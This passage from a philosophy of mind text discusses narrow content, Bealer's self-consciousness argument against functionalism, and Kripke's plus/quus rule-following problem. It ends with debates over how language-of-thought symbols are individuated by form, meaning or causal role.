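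He is right that we can talk about narrow contents, but Stich's brackets and Fodor's function both rely on broad content. To know which function goes with the woman's brain state, we would have to know what the state would be about in each context. We can't work that out from the state's functional role unless we already have a theory of how roles and contexts together produce broad content. Fodor's function therefore makes Baker's cases consistent with functionalism, but it doesn't define content in functional terms. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, goes further and argues that a functionalist theory of narrow content based on a language of thought has exactly the same structure as Stich's purely syntactic theory of mind.

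Narrow contents may not correspond one to one with functional states. Stich supposes that a trusted informant tells Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a fat cat in the room. She believes it, as Stich would in her place, so their beliefs have the same broad content and the same bracketed content. But many sights and sounds would cause this belief in Stich but not in Keller, so the two states differ in functional role. Kenneth Taylor answers that on Fodor's definition the narrow contents might differ too, because the two thoughts might have different broad contents in some other context. Stich replies that he isn't sure what a context is supposed to be.

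Baker (1994) questions whether psychologists need narrow content. Fodor had argued that sciences classify things by their causal powers, and that a difference in broad content alone is not a difference in causal power. Oscar₁ drills for water and Oscar₂ drills for XYZ, but Fodor discounted this because it is a conceptual truth that water-thoughts lead to water-drilling. He held that a difference counts as one in causal power only if its connection with the effects is not conceptual.

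To meet this test, Baker puts her two duplicates on quiz shows in their own communities. Each has to identify a piece of nephrite and answers, "The stone is jade." The English speaker wins and retires on the prize, while her duplicate loses and returns to a dreary job. Having a belief with particular truth conditions does not conceptually guarantee a winning answer, so Baker concludes that broad content passes Fodor's test.

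The example is less decisive than it seems, because the prize depends on how people at the studio use the word. Suppose that the English speaker had flown to the other community just before its show. She would still have believed, correctly, that the stone was jadeite or nephrite, but she would have lost by answering "jade". In Baker's story, the contestants' beliefs and the judges' verdicts differ together because local usage affects both. Baker does consider comparisons across contexts, and she argues that any test of this kind strict enough to exclude broad content would also exclude properties such as being a planet, which Fodor accepts as explanatory. Fodor later abandoned the idea that narrow content is important for psychology. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne have since argued more generally that no content is both narrow and theoretically significant, as Sawyer explains in *The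 Nature of Content*.

### Bealer's argument from self-consciousness

Bealer's objection in *The Self-Consciousness Argument* doesn't depend on the thinker's surroundings. It concerns thoughts about one's own mental states. With pain as the example, the argument runs as follows:

1. A complete psychological theory includes principles with one mental term inside the that-clause of another. For instance, anyone who is in pain and considers whether she is will believe that she is in pain.
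2. A reductive definition cannot contain undefined mental terms, so the Ramsey-Lewis method must also replace "in pain" inside the that-clause.
3. "In pain" stands for the same property in both places, so the same variable must replace it. The principle becomes: anyone who has P and considers the matter bears R to the proposition that she has P.
4. The states and relations that satisfy the theory are physical. In humans, P might be having firing C-fibres, a stand-in for whatever neuroscientists discover.
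5. By the functional definition of belief, anyone who bears R to a proposition believes it.
6. So anyone who is in pain and considers the matter believes that her C-fibres are firing.

The conclusion is false, because nobody finds out about her nerve fibres just by noticing that she is in pain. ("Considers" is also a mental term and gets its own variable, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The first premise is hard for functionalists to reject, since Lewis and Sydney Shoemaker both held that awareness of this kind is part of what defines a mental state.

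Some philosophers in Lewis's tradition would say that human pain is the firing of C-fibres, and that a belief about one is therefore a belief about the other, even if the believer has never heard of C-fibres. Bealer replies with an example in which a human and a creature with a different physical make-up each think that they are thinking something. Both can infer that *someone* is thinking something, and so agree with each other. If the human's thought were about one physical relation and the creature's about another, they couldn't reach this agreement.

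Bealer argues that Field's division still faces the problem when we ask what an inner sentence means. The division seems to avoid the problem because a person in pain acquires an inner sentence rather than a relation to a proposition about pain. But suppose "B" is an inner word for believing. On Field's account, believing *q* is having a sentence that means *q* in one's belief box. To define what "B" stands for in this way, we must already have said what every sentence that might be in the box means, including sentences that contain "B".

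Some ordinary beliefs would be left out if a functionalist tried to proceed in stages, first giving meanings to sentences without "B", then to sentences about the beliefs those express, and so on. If a friend says that most people believe many things, and we believe her, her remark is about belief in general, including our belief in the remark itself.

Bealer's own solution is to drop the requirement that the variables stand for physical states and relations. They can then stand for mental properties themselves, so that pain is the property that plays the pain role, and a belief about one's own pain is about pain rather than C-fibres. Shoemaker, who had defended the standard definitions, came to accept such definitions.

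Bealer's definitions create a problem for physicalists. On the standard functional definitions, if a system's physical states fit the defined pattern, it follows by logic that the system has the corresponding mental states. This doesn't follow on Bealer's definitions, so the connection must be either a brute necessity or a contingent law of nature. Bealer prefers a law and therefore gives up materialism. A non-reductive physicalist would have to choose the necessity, and would still face Melnyk's demand for an explanation of it.

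### Båve's defence and what remains

In *Self-Consciousness and Reductive Functionalism*, Båve considers Bealer's argument conclusive against standard reductive functionalism but not against every version. Bealer assumes that the content of an inner word for pain is the property of being in pain. Båve rejects this in favour of *conceptual role semantics*, which Block (1986) presents as a variant of functionalism about meaning. On this view, the content of a concept is its role in thinking. For example, someone uses the concept *and* if believing two propositions disposes her to believe a certain compound of them, and believing the compound disposes her to believe each one. This description leaves out what the concept refers to.

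In Båve's revised theory, anyone who is in pain and considers whether she is will believe a proposition that combines the *concept* of pain with her concept of herself. The theory gives the concept of pain a different variable from pain itself, since the two are distinct. Suppose that C-fibre firing realises pain in her and that some other physical event type, K, plays the role of the concept. Then the theory implies only that when her C-fibres fire, she comes to have a belief that has K as a part, not that she has any belief about C-fibres.

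This works only if the theory does not state that the concept of pain refers to pain. If it did, replacing "pain" with a variable would make her concept refer to the firing of her C-fibres, and Bealer's argument would succeed again. Båve admits that his version fails if nobody can identify the concept without mentioning what it refers to. He explains reference separately, by "best fit". Roughly, a concept refers to whatever best satisfies the beliefs in which it occurs, with some preference for more natural candidates.

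This is a good reply to Bealer, but it doesn't reduce content in the sense at issue here. Satisfying a belief means being something the belief is true of, and "true of" is a semantic expression. Baker's duplicates also have beliefs with the same inner roles, so best fit alone would give their concepts of jade the same reference. Båve can separate them by letting conceptual roles include causal relations to outside things, as he allows, but he would then have to say which relations count, as would any functionalist who extends roles beyond the body.

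Båve mentions, but doesn't pursue, another possible reply, that the fact that an inner word means pain is irreducible. A reductionist can't accept this, but a non-reductive physicalist can combine it with the first half of Field's account, defining believing\* by its causes and effects and leaving "means that" undefined. Bealer's argument doesn't affect that definition, because a theory of believing\* can describe inner sentences by their syntax and needs no that-clauses. Baker's 1985 argument doesn't affect it either, since her two thinkers can believe\* the same sentence even if it means something different for each of them. The definition does, however, require the woman's brain states to be sentences of particular types, with a particular structure, independently of what they mean.

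## Whether physical facts settle what is meant

Suppose that one of the woman's inner symbols is a plus sign. A non-reductive physicalist who leaves "means that" undefined still believes that the physical facts settle whether this symbol stands for addition. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that nothing settles it. Kripke presented the argument as Ludwig Wittgenstein's, in the form in which it had struck him, so many philosophers call his reading of Wittgenstein "Kripkenstein", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*.

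### Plus and quus

Kripke defines a function called *quus*, written ⊕:

- x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

So 40 quus 50 is 90, just as 40 plus 50 is. But 68 plus 57 is 125, while 68 quus 57 is 5.

Suppose the woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers "125". Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes a "bizarre" sceptic who asks why she is so sure that she should not have said "5". The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but doubts that the woman used "+" to mean plus in the past. Every sum she has done fits quus equally well, and if she meant quus, 5 is the answer that accords with her past use.

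She can't reply that she once told herself to answer "125" in this case, because the case had never come up. Saying that she was following a general rule, such as counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result, doesn't help either, because she has also used the word "count" only a finite number of times. Her use of it fits a rule that differs from counting once a heap is large enough.

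Someone who knew every calculation the woman had ever done would be no better placed to answer the sceptic, so the problem is not one of memory. The sceptic concludes that there was no fact about what she meant. The conclusion also applies to the present, since nothing relevant has changed.

### What she would have answered

The obvious reply is that the facts about the woman include what she *would* have said. Before anyone asked her for 68 + 57, she was already disposed to say "125". This rules out quus as Kripke defines it, and it suggests the general theory that she means plus by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers, she is disposed to give their sum when asked. But people are disposed to make mistakes with some numbers, and other numbers are too large for them to add at all.

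Suppose that someone tends to forget to carry. Asked for 68 + 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes down 5, forgets the 1, adds 6 and 5, and arrives at 115. We would say that she means plus and has made a mistake. On the dispositional theory, the answers she is disposed to give settle what she means, so she means a function that yields 115 for these numbers, and her answer is correct. A defender of the theory might count only the answers she would give in good conditions, such as when she is rested and undistracted. Kripke replies that some people forget to carry even then. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, adds that good conditions vary with the thinker. Jabba the Hutt, the alien gangster from *Star Wars*, might add best when short of sleep and surrounded by noise. If meaning addition consisted in adding correctly in conditions that suit humans, he couldn't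 mean addition.

The woman's dispositions are also finite, which is a separate problem. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she is not disposed to give any answer. Boghossian calls these numbers inaccessible and redefines quus so that it differs from plus only for them. Everything she has said or would say then fits both functions.

Simon Blackburn objects that finite things can have infinitely many dispositions, as a glass is disposed to break when struck at any of infinitely many angles. But the glass would break at any of those angles as it is, whereas the woman could not answer every sum as she is. C. B. Martin and John Heil suggest that her mastery of addition is ready for numbers of any size and that she lacks only the capacity to take them in, just as a glass is still fragile when packing prevents it from breaking. Boghossian answers that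 the packing is external to the glass, while the limits on the woman's memory and lifespan are her own. He also asks what makes the supposedly "ready" part of her brain follow the rule for addition, since it too will eventually break down. The same question arises for any computing mechanism.

A bolder reply appeals to *idealised dispositions*, meaning how she would answer if she had a far larger brain and lived as long as she needed. Kripke objected that nobody knows what would happen to her, and that she might go mad. Boghossian notes that this shows only that we can't yet assert the theory, not that it is false. He objects instead that the woman doesn't have these dispositions. Similarly, a Volkswagen Golf can't overtake a twelve-cylinder Bentley at full speed, even though it would if it were as powerful as a Ferrari.

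The comparison isn't decisive, since scientists often idealise, as when a physicist says how far a spring would stretch if it did not snap. A harder problem is choosing the right idealisation without assuming what the woman means. We could imagine enlarging her brain so that she went on giving sums, or so that she said "5" beyond some point. Kripke observed that we really have in mind an enlargement that lets her carry out her *intentions* for "+", and the sceptic is asking what those intentions were.

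### Boghossian's argument from holism

In *Naturalizing Content* (1991), Boghossian argues that error is as hard to exclude for thoughts about things we can perceive, such as birds, as it is for thoughts about numbers. He is arguing against any theory on which a symbol means whatever would cause it in some favoured situation. For the inner word "magpie", this would be a situation in which only a magpie could make someone think that there is a magpie in front of her. The theorist has to describe the situation without intentional or semantic terms.

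The argument rests on *holism* about how people form beliefs:

1. What someone comes to believe in response to what she perceives depends on what else she believes.
2. Given suitable background beliefs, almost anything can cause almost any belief.
3. So a situation in which only magpies cause magpie thoughts must exclude every set of background beliefs that could lead from something else to a magpie thought.
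4. There is no end to these sets, and no description free of intentional terms could exclude them all.
5. So no such description picks out the favoured situation.

In Boghossian's example, someone in Australia mistakes a currawong for a magpie because she believes that there are no currawongs in Australia. Or she might make the mistake because she trusts whatever the Pope says, and the Pope has said that this bird is a magpie. Better light and healthier eyes would not correct the mistake in either case.

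Boghossian adds that even if we found a suitable description by chance, we could never establish that it was suitable. To check that some physical condition excludes the belief about the Pope, we would have to know what physical conditions that belief requires. We can't learn this from a theory that gives only sufficient conditions for meaning. Even if the theory also gave necessary conditions, we would still have an endless list of beliefs to check.

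The fourth step is the most doubtful. A short description can exclude infinitely many things without listing them, as "even" excludes every odd number. The argument therefore requires that the misleading beliefs have nothing in common that a non-intentional description could capture. This is plausible but not proven, because a belief about the Pope and a belief about Australian wildlife are misleading here only because of their contents and the way they combine with other beliefs. In a two-part paper, Alan Weir sketches a behaviourist account of the difference between how people apply a term and how they ought to, and Alexander Miller replies directly to Boghossian's argument.

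The point about checking concerns what we could know, so such a condition may still exist. But the point does count against anyone who, like Boghossian's physicalist, wants a condition we can recognise as sufficient.

### Ross's argument for immateriality

James Ross used the same indeterminacy to argue that some thinking is not physical. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues as follows:

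1. Some thinking has one definite form, such as adding, and no form incompatible with it.
2. No physical process has one such form to the exclusion of all incompatible ones, and neither does any function that links physical states.
3. So some thinking is not wholly a physical process or a function among physical states.

The word "wholly" matters, because Ross allows that thought may need a physical medium such as speech.

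He supports the first premise with logic as well as arithmetic. Someone who infers "q" from "p" and "if p then q" uses a form of reasoning that could never lead from truths to a falsehood, whatever sentences replace "p" and "q". If it were indeterminate whether she was using this form or one that fails in other cases, her reasoning would not be valid. So her single inference must have this form, even though she will never make every other inference of that form.

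For the second premise, Ross describes a function that matches addition for 10⁴⁰ years and is one too high after that. Everything a calculator does before it wears out fits both this function and addition. Kripke's sceptic would say there is no fact about which function the machine computes. Ross concludes instead that it computes neither. He thinks it only simulates adding, and "adds the way puppets walk". He also thinks that defining thought by its functional role doesn't help, because incompatible functions link the same physical states equally well.

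A physicalist might say that we, too, only simulate adding. Ross replies that the physicalist can say this only if she has a definite idea of what adding is, and that idea is already a thought with a definite form. This is a good reply to someone who denies that any thought is determinate, but it does not explain *how* a thought comes to be determinate.

This gap also weakens the second premise. The woman has finitely many thoughts whether or not they are physical, and she never thinks about the inaccessible numbers. If her finite record leaves open which function a physical process realises, it does the same for an immaterial process. Ross holds that adding is not a series of outputs and that its form is wholly present in each act of thinking. But a physicalist can ask why an immaterial act could have this feature and a physical one could not. The calculator example doesn't settle this,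 because it concerns only outputs.

### Scepticism, irreducibility and immateriality

We can compare the conclusions that philosophers draw from quus by setting out three claims that cannot all be true:

- *Determinacy*: by "+", the woman means plus and not any function like quus.
- *Dependence*: what she means depends wholly on the physical facts.
- *Underdetermination*: the physical facts could be exactly as they are while she meant some function like quus.

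Kripke's sceptic denies that what we mean is determinate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptical challenge targets facts about the contents of thoughts as well as the meanings of words. Kripke's Wittgenstein then offers a "sceptical solution", on which we may continue to say that people mean addition, roughly when their answers agree with ours, although no fact about them makes this true. Ross accepts that what we mean is determinate but denies that it depends on physical facts.

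Calling meaning irreducible does not avoid the choice. If "irreducible" means that meaning is a further fact, which the physical facts leave open, then dependence is false. A non-reductive *physicalist* has to reject underdetermination and hold that the physical facts settle that the woman means plus, even though no reduction shows how.

The step from "the physical facts do not entail it" to "it is irreducible" therefore depends on how the premise is read. It could mean that nobody could work out what the woman means from the physical facts by reasoning alone, or that those facts could have been the same while she meant something else. Scott Soames argues that Kripke slides between the two. In Boghossian's summary, Soames accepts that Kripke makes a good case for the first claim, but says that meaning might still be related to physical facts as water is to H₂O, through a connection that nobody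 can discover by analysing concepts.

The non-reductive physicalist needs an argument against reduction that does not also count against dependence, and neither reading gives her one. If the problem is only that we can't work out the connection between physical facts and meaning by reasoning alone, scientists or philosophers might still discover a general physical condition for someone to mean plus, and meaning would then be reducible. If the physical facts don't settle what is meant, physicalism about meaning is false.

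Boghossian thinks the problem of error supplies part of an argument against reduction that still lets physical facts fix what each person means. The lack of a general description of the conditions in which people make no errors doesn't prevent physical facts from doing this. He also argues that a woman is disposed to answer "125" to "68 + 57" partly *because* she means plus by "+". Nothing explains itself, so meaning plus cannot be the same thing as having that disposition. But a reductionist could instead identify meaning plus with whatever physical state underlies the disposition, since that state could explain the disposition without explaining itself.

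Boghossian thinks finitude also threatens dependence. He considers whether physical facts other than the woman's dispositions to give answers could settle what she means. Her habits of checking her work do not extend to inaccessible numbers. Her causal history doesn't seem relevant to an abstract object such as a function. Deferring to experts would not help, because experts are finite too. He concludes that if only naturalistic facts determine what we mean, what we mean is indeterminate. He leaves open how far this applies to words like "dog", but notes that a theory has to explain why "dog" applies to every possible dog and not just the finite number of actual ones.

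A non-reductive physicalist could answer, as Paul Horwich does, that explanations end somewhere, and that they may end with the fact that people with dispositions like ours mean plus. Boghossian accepts that explanations end, but thinks some claims about where they end are not credible. In an example he borrows from Stephen Schiffer, a photographer says, "Stand over there!" It is hard to believe that anything about the photographer's mind or surroundings sets a perfectly sharp boundary within which the other person must stand. Boghossian also points out that Horwich's answer has an odd consequence. Anyone whose dispositions fitted one of the functions like quus would mean plus, because those dispositions would fit plus too. No human could then mean the quus-like function by an undefined symbol, and we would want to know what makes plus special.

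### Lewis on natural properties and charity

Lewis answers that plus is more *natural* than its rivals. He held that some properties mark real similarities between things and others do not. For example, Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then, so two grue emeralds can differ in colour. If a speaker's use of a word fits several properties equally well, the word stands for the most natural of them, according to Lewis's theory. Philosophers who extend this idea to functions say that "+" stands for plus because quus has an arbitrary exception.

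Boghossian doubts that Lewis's idea of naturalness extends to mathematical functions. If "natural" just means whatever makes plus the right answer, it names a solution without providing one. If we explain it through similarity or laws of nature, it is not clear how it applies to functions, which don't resemble one another as green emeralds do. We can't say that plus is more natural because it is easier to define, since that depends on the vocabulary we start from. Someone whose basic term was "quus" would need an exception clause to define plus. A defender of Lewis therefore has to say that plus is more natural whatever the vocabulary. Many mathematicians would find that easy to believe, but it commits the physicalist to an objective ranking of functions that physics does not obviously supply.

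Naturalness is only part of Lewis's theory. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he asked how the facts about a man called Karl, described without intentional terms, determine what Karl believes and wants. On his theory, the correct interpretation is the one that makes Karl most reasonable overall, a requirement known as *charity*. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, gives an example in which Karl sees a rock flying towards his head and moves away. We could interpret him as believing that the rock is moving away from him, wanting it to hit him, and thinking that his movement will magically bring it back. This fits his behaviour, but charity counts against it, because his experience gives him reason to believe that the rock is coming towards him, and it would be unreasonable to want it to hit him.

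Charity does not require Karl to be perfectly rational, so the theory leaves room for mistakes and even mental illness. Charity explains why many perverse interpretations are wrong, but it can't settle the choice between plus and its rivals at inaccessible numbers, since nothing Karl does there would be more or less reasonable. The theory still needs naturalness to settle that choice.

Davidson thought that the role of rationality in interpretation rules out strict laws linking the mental with the physical, whereas Lewis hoped to make rationality part of a reduction of the mental to the physical. Pautz doubts that this can work, because a theory that relies on what someone has *reason* to believe is "up to its ears in normativity". The problem is especially clear for desires. Lewis wanted interpreters to assign desires that fit what is valuable, but elsewhere he explained value in terms of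 what people would desire to desire, which makes the account circular.

A non-reductive physicalist doesn't have to reduce reasons. She could use the principle of charity to explain how facts about Karl's experiences and actions settle his beliefs, and leave "reason to believe" undefined. This would explain part of how mental content depends on physical facts, but it would start from facts about what Karl perceives and does, which already seem to be intentional.

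### Conscious experience as a source of content

Pautz calls this the source problem for Lewis's theory, and he proposes that conscious experience solves it. He distinguishes his proposal from a simpler view, which he attributes to Galen Strawson and Philip Goff among others, that thinking that 68 plus 57 is 125 is itself a special conscious experience whose content is plus and not quus. Pautz objects that the simpler view requires a vast number of unexplained laws, each linking some pattern of neural activity with a particular content. If such experiences are independent of everything else in the mind, the view also allows bizarre cases. Karl might see the rock coming, fear it and move out of the way while secretly judging that only a stationary red cube is in front of him. Defenders of the simpler view could deny that the experiences are independent, but they would then have to explain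 why thoughts depend on other experiences and on dispositions to act.

Pautz's own account has four stages:

1. Karl's brain states give him experiences with simple contents, such as colours, shapes and movements.
2. These experiences give him reasons, and the most charitable interpretation of him in the light of those reasons fixes his basic beliefs and desires. He can now believe that there are three shells on the ground.
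3. He and his community use these beliefs to give meanings to their first words, and introduce further words by rules for using them.
4. By understanding and accepting sentences with these new words, Karl comes to have beliefs that he couldn't have had without language, such as that there are 167 shells in a pile.

Before Karl has a language, nothing in his experience could give him a reason to believe there are 167 shells rather than 168. An interpreter following the principle of charity would therefore never attribute one of these beliefs to him over the other, even if a hidden mechanism in his brain made him wave his arms whenever there were exactly 167.

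J. R. G. Williams has developed a reductive version of Lewis's theory, on which Karl's visual states represent whatever they have the biological function of tracking. Pautz objects by imagining a planet where every black object contains a red one, every white object contains a green one, and a chemical process keeps the inner and outer colours correlated. When Karl looks at a black object, his brain tracks both the black surface and the red interior. The physical facts don't seem to favour either, but Pautz thinks it is incoherent to suppose that Karl's experience could be indeterminate between blackish and reddish. He concludes that being conscious of a colour is not a tracking relation or any other physical relation. A reductionist might reply that one of the two tracking relations is the relation of being conscious of something. Pautz finds this arbitrary, because the two relations are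 so similar, yet only one would give Karl a reason for belief.

Consciousness only partly answers Kripke's sceptic. In Pautz's example, experience helps Karl form beliefs about small numbers, and language helps him form beliefs about larger ones, but Karl's dispositions are still finite when he introduces "+". Pautz then appeals to the simplest or most natural rule for using the symbol, so his account depends on the notion of naturalness that Boghossian criticises.

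The account is also neutral about physicalism, since a dualist can treat the laws connecting Karl's brain states with his experiences as contingent, and a non-reductive physicalist can treat them as necessary. The physicalist could then explain how Karl's experiences help to settle his beliefs, but she would still face Melnyk's demand to explain the experiences themselves.

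## What makes a physical state a symbol of a given type

Kripke's sceptic asks what the woman's plus sign stands for, but he takes for granted that she has used the same sign each time. If she writes the sign on paper, anyone can check this by looking. If the sign is an inner symbol, some fact about her brain has to make two of its states tokens of the same symbol. Field's definition of believing\* also depends on such facts.

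### Why a physicalist needs syntax

When a woman works out that the match is off because of the rain, her earlier beliefs cause the conclusion and their contents entail it. A physicalist wants to explain why the causal and logical relations line up. Content seems unable to cause the conclusion by itself, because the rain and the match are outside her head and her neurons respond only to what reaches them. Voltages can cause it, but one voltage doesn't entail another. Language-of-thought theorists therefore want syntax to have physical properties that can cause behaviour and a structure that mirrors meaning.

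In *The Language of Thought*, Crane (1990) describes inner sentences as "causal surrogates" for contents. The thought that Alf is hairy shares one part with the thought that Alf is corpulent and another with the thought that Harold is hairy. If reasoning depends on these shared parts, the surrogates must have corresponding parts, so the same inner word for Alf has to occur in both thoughts about him.

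Fodor calls the physical form of an inner symbol its "shape", but printed language shows that being the same symbol is different from having the same shape. In Crane's example, "The pope likes fish" and "THE POPE LIKES FISH" look different but are the same sentence. Conversely, the English capital P and the Greek capital rho look the same but are different letters. A sentence with one shape can also have two structures, as in "Flying planes can be dangerous", which may be about planes in flight or about piloting them.

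Crane argues that this kind of ambiguity can't arise in thought. A sentence is ambiguous when it could express either of two thoughts, but a thought doesn't express a further thought. So within one person's language of thought, a difference in syntax always requires a difference in physical form. But two tokens of the same inner symbol will differ physically in many ways that don't affect their type, just as the colour of ink doesn't affect spelling. Readers know which differences matter in print because they have learned an alphabet. Nobody reads the brain like this, so something else has to determine which physical differences matter there.

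### Physical form, meaning and causal role

In *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, Aydede (2000) considers three things that could make two tokens the same symbol: their physical form, their meaning and their causal role.

Physical form could plausibly make two tokens in one person's head symbols of the same type. The woman's brain might produce the same pattern of activity whenever she thinks of rain. The pattern could be fairly abstract, as an "A" has the same shape in sand and in wax. If physical form also determines type across different people, the woman and the postman have the same inner sentence only if they are in the same type of neural state. Aydede admits that nobody has disproved this, but he considers it extremely unlikely for beliefs with specific contents.

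If a symbol's meaning determines its type, two people whose inner sentences both mean that it is raining have the same sentence, however different their neurons are. This makes people easy to compare, but it creates a difficulty that is clearest within one mind. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and wanted not to marry his mother, and Jocasta was his mother. Explaining why he married her requires two symbols for the same woman. But if an inner name means just the person it refers to, his names for Jocasta and for his mother are a single symbol.

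A similar problem arises when we compare symbols in different people. Suppose a frightened crowd runs to where they think Superman is, though none of them would run to Clark Kent. They must have more in common than an inner name that refers to this man, since "Clark Kent" refers to him too. A defender of the semantic answer could say that the two names differ in meaning because they play different roles in people's thinking, but then causal role would determine which symbols belong to the same type.

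In 1994, Fodor proposed a test, based on causal role, for symbols within a single computing machine. Two marks on the machine's tape are tokens of the same symbol if replacing either with the other would never change the output of any operation the machine can perform. A word processor might ignore capitals when it searches a text, but it prints "a" and "A" differently, so by this test they are different symbols for that machine. The test uses no semantic words, but to apply it we must already know what the machine's operations are and be able to recognise its output states.

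We might extend the test to two machines by asking whether they would treat the two tokens alike in every computational context. Aydede objects that this makes sense only if the machines have the same architecture, run the same program and perhaps store the same background information. If we assumed all that about two people, we would be assuming what we wanted to explain. Fodor had said in 1980 that we "may have to face the possibility of indeterminacy" here.

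### The difficulty of comparing thinkers

A functionalist could instead try to describe the role of each symbol and look for people in whom something plays that role. The rules of logic are not enough for this, because they apply to all symbols alike. A thinker can derive the "then" clause of any conditional from the conditional and its "if" clause. The description therefore has to include links between particular symbols. For example, anyone who has the inner sentence "x is a bachelor" in her belief box will tend to get "x is unmarried" there too.

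Suppose the postman also tends to conclude that bachelors are neurotic, and the woman does not. If every tendency counts, his inner word and hers have different roles and so are different symbols. The same is then true of most words in any two people who hold different opinions. If only some tendencies count, the functionalist has to say which, and might choose those that nobody could lack while still having the symbol, such as the tendency to infer "unmarried" from "bachelor".

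There are too few lawlike links between symbols to give each symbol a role of its own. In an example Aydede quotes from Ned Block, cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. Once we replace all these words with variables, the two patterns are the same, so nothing distinguishes "cat" from "dog". The functionalist can add more links, such as one from "tiger" to "dangerous", but then people who don't think tigers are dangerous would count as lacking the symbol "tiger". Aydede concludes that a theory can't give every symbol a unique role, rely only on lawlike links and still apply to many people.

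This argument counts equally against functional theories of narrow content, since they rely on the same roles. Philosophers who turn to syntax because people rarely share functional roles will face the same problem. Aydede thinks Fodor did this when he began relying on broad content alone and used syntax to distinguish symbols with the same reference. Syntax may distinguish the symbols in Oedipus's head, but this doesn't explain what the members of the crowd have in common.

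Some philosophers still prefer to sort symbols by causal role. The blog post *On Individuating LOT Symbols* defends sorting them by their total computational role and rejects sorting them by meaning. If Aydede is right, two people will seldom share a symbol on this view. They could still share beliefs, since Field's account requires only that they have inner sentences with the same meaning. But psychologists would find it hard to state laws that cover both people's inner sentences without mentioning what the sentences mean.

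Sorting symbols by causal role also raises a problem about explanation. Language-of-thought theorists say that a symbol has its effects *because of* its syntax, but this explains little if the symbol has that syntax because it has those effects. Aydede finds both claims in the literature and points out that they can't both be true in the same sense. A functionalist could reply that a token's physical form causes its effects, and that we use the effects only to classify the form. Similarly, a key's cut lets it open the front door, and we call it the front-door key because it opens that door. On this reply, syntax classifies the physical causes and is not a further cause.

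### Stich's psychology without meaning

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich keeps the idea of inner sentences but argues that a scientific psychology should treat them as uninterpreted strings of symbols.

One of Stich's reasons is the case of Mrs T, an elderly woman who is losing her memory. When asked what happened to President McKinley, she answers that he was assassinated, although she no longer knows who he was or what assassination and dying are. Stich thinks we would all deny that she believes McKinley was assassinated. He infers that whether we attribute a belief to someone depends on her other beliefs and on how closely they resemble ours, which makes content too vague and too relative to the observer for science. Yet if Mrs T also accepts "If McKinley was assassinated, he was buried in Ohio", she can still conclude "McKinley was buried in Ohio". We can explain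 this inference by the form of her inner strings, without settling what she believes.

On Stich's approach, the psychologist specifies a set of strings with a grammar and maps brain states onto them. Such a mapping from physical states to symbols is one kind of *interpretation scheme*; another kind maps symbols to contents. She then looks for laws according to which the formal relations among the strings mirror the causal relations among the brain states. Some of these states play a belief-like role and others a desire-like role, but the theory attributes no content to any of them.

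Stich also uses causal role to fix the type, since he counts a brain state as a token of a particular string if it satisfies enough of the theory's generalisations. He thought this made a person's other beliefs irrelevant, because the generalisations concern what a state *would* cause in various conditions. Aydede replies that generalisations about particular strings in effect describe a person's opinions. Mrs T would presumably no longer go from "assassinated" to "dead". If the theory uses this link to identify the string, it excludes her just as our everyday judgements do.

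### Crane's argument that syntax requires semantics

Crane has a different objection to Stich, which would apply even if there were only one thinker in the world:

1. An inner sentence has many non-semantic properties, including chemical ones, and most of them are not syntactic.
2. So anyone who says that the mind has syntax must explain which properties are syntactic, and how syntactic structure differs from other causal structure.
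3. A theorist who makes no use of meaning can either try to preserve the generalisations of everyday psychology or ignore them.
4. If she tries to preserve them, she has to classify behaviour as they do, and this classification depends on content.
5. If she ignores them, she has no reason to call the structure she finds syntactic.
6. So if there is a language of thought, it has semantics as well as syntax.

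Crane supports the fourth premise by pointing to the many ways to greet a friend. You can wave, say "hi", punch him playfully on the arm or pretend to ignore him. These movements have little in common physically. He thinks they are all greetings because their causes share some content. Stich accepts that psychology needs descriptions of behaviour that are neither intentional nor purely physical, but admits that he doesn't know what they would be.

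To support the fifth premise, Crane imagines someone who studies the trains in south-east England and decides they form a syntactic system. Its basic symbols are engines and carriages. A "well-formed" train has an engine and at least one carriage, and the timetable contains the rules. The 16.05 from Cambridge to Liverpool Street is whichever train fills that place in the timetable. It is absurd to conclude that the railway has a syntax, even though the description fits. Crane thinks a psychologist who ignores meaning is no more entitled to say that the mind has a syntax.

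Crane allows that we can *describe* syntax without mentioning meaning. Linguists may do this for English, but they don't conclude that English sentences are meaningless. We could also invent shapes and rules for combining them, and call the rules a syntax. That would be a stipulation, whereas a language of thought is supposed to be something psychologists could discover.

The fourth premise is a serious problem for Stich if he wants to explain everything that everyday psychology explains. The fifth is less secure. A train's departure time from Cambridge does not depend on the order of its carriages, but an inner sentence's effects are supposed to depend on the order of its parts. Stich could use this difference to distinguish syntactic structure from the structure of a railway. Enzymes that cut DNA at a particular sequence also respond to the order of parts, and we can describe how without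 deciding whether DNA means anything. Crane could refuse to call this syntax. He says that we should not make a fetish of the word, but insists that Stich must find a structure in the mind that is neither semantic nor merely physiological. Crane's argument shows how much Stich has left unexplained, but it doesn't show that such a structure is impossible.

Philosophers of computation still disagree about whether meaning helps to determine a computational state's type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Shagrir (2020) holds that it does for every state, Rescorla (2014) that it does for some states but not others, and Piccinini (2008) that it never does. Even someone who agrees with Shagrir can deny that a computer *responds* to meaning, because meaning might help to determine which symbol a state is while physical form alone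 determines what happens next.

### Horst on convention

Another answer, based on printed letters, is that convention fixes a symbol's type. Horst (1996) argues in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* that this is true of all symbols in the ordinary sense of the word. Any mark with the right shape to be a P also has the right shape to be a rho. It can be a P only because some community has a letter P and shared practices for using it.

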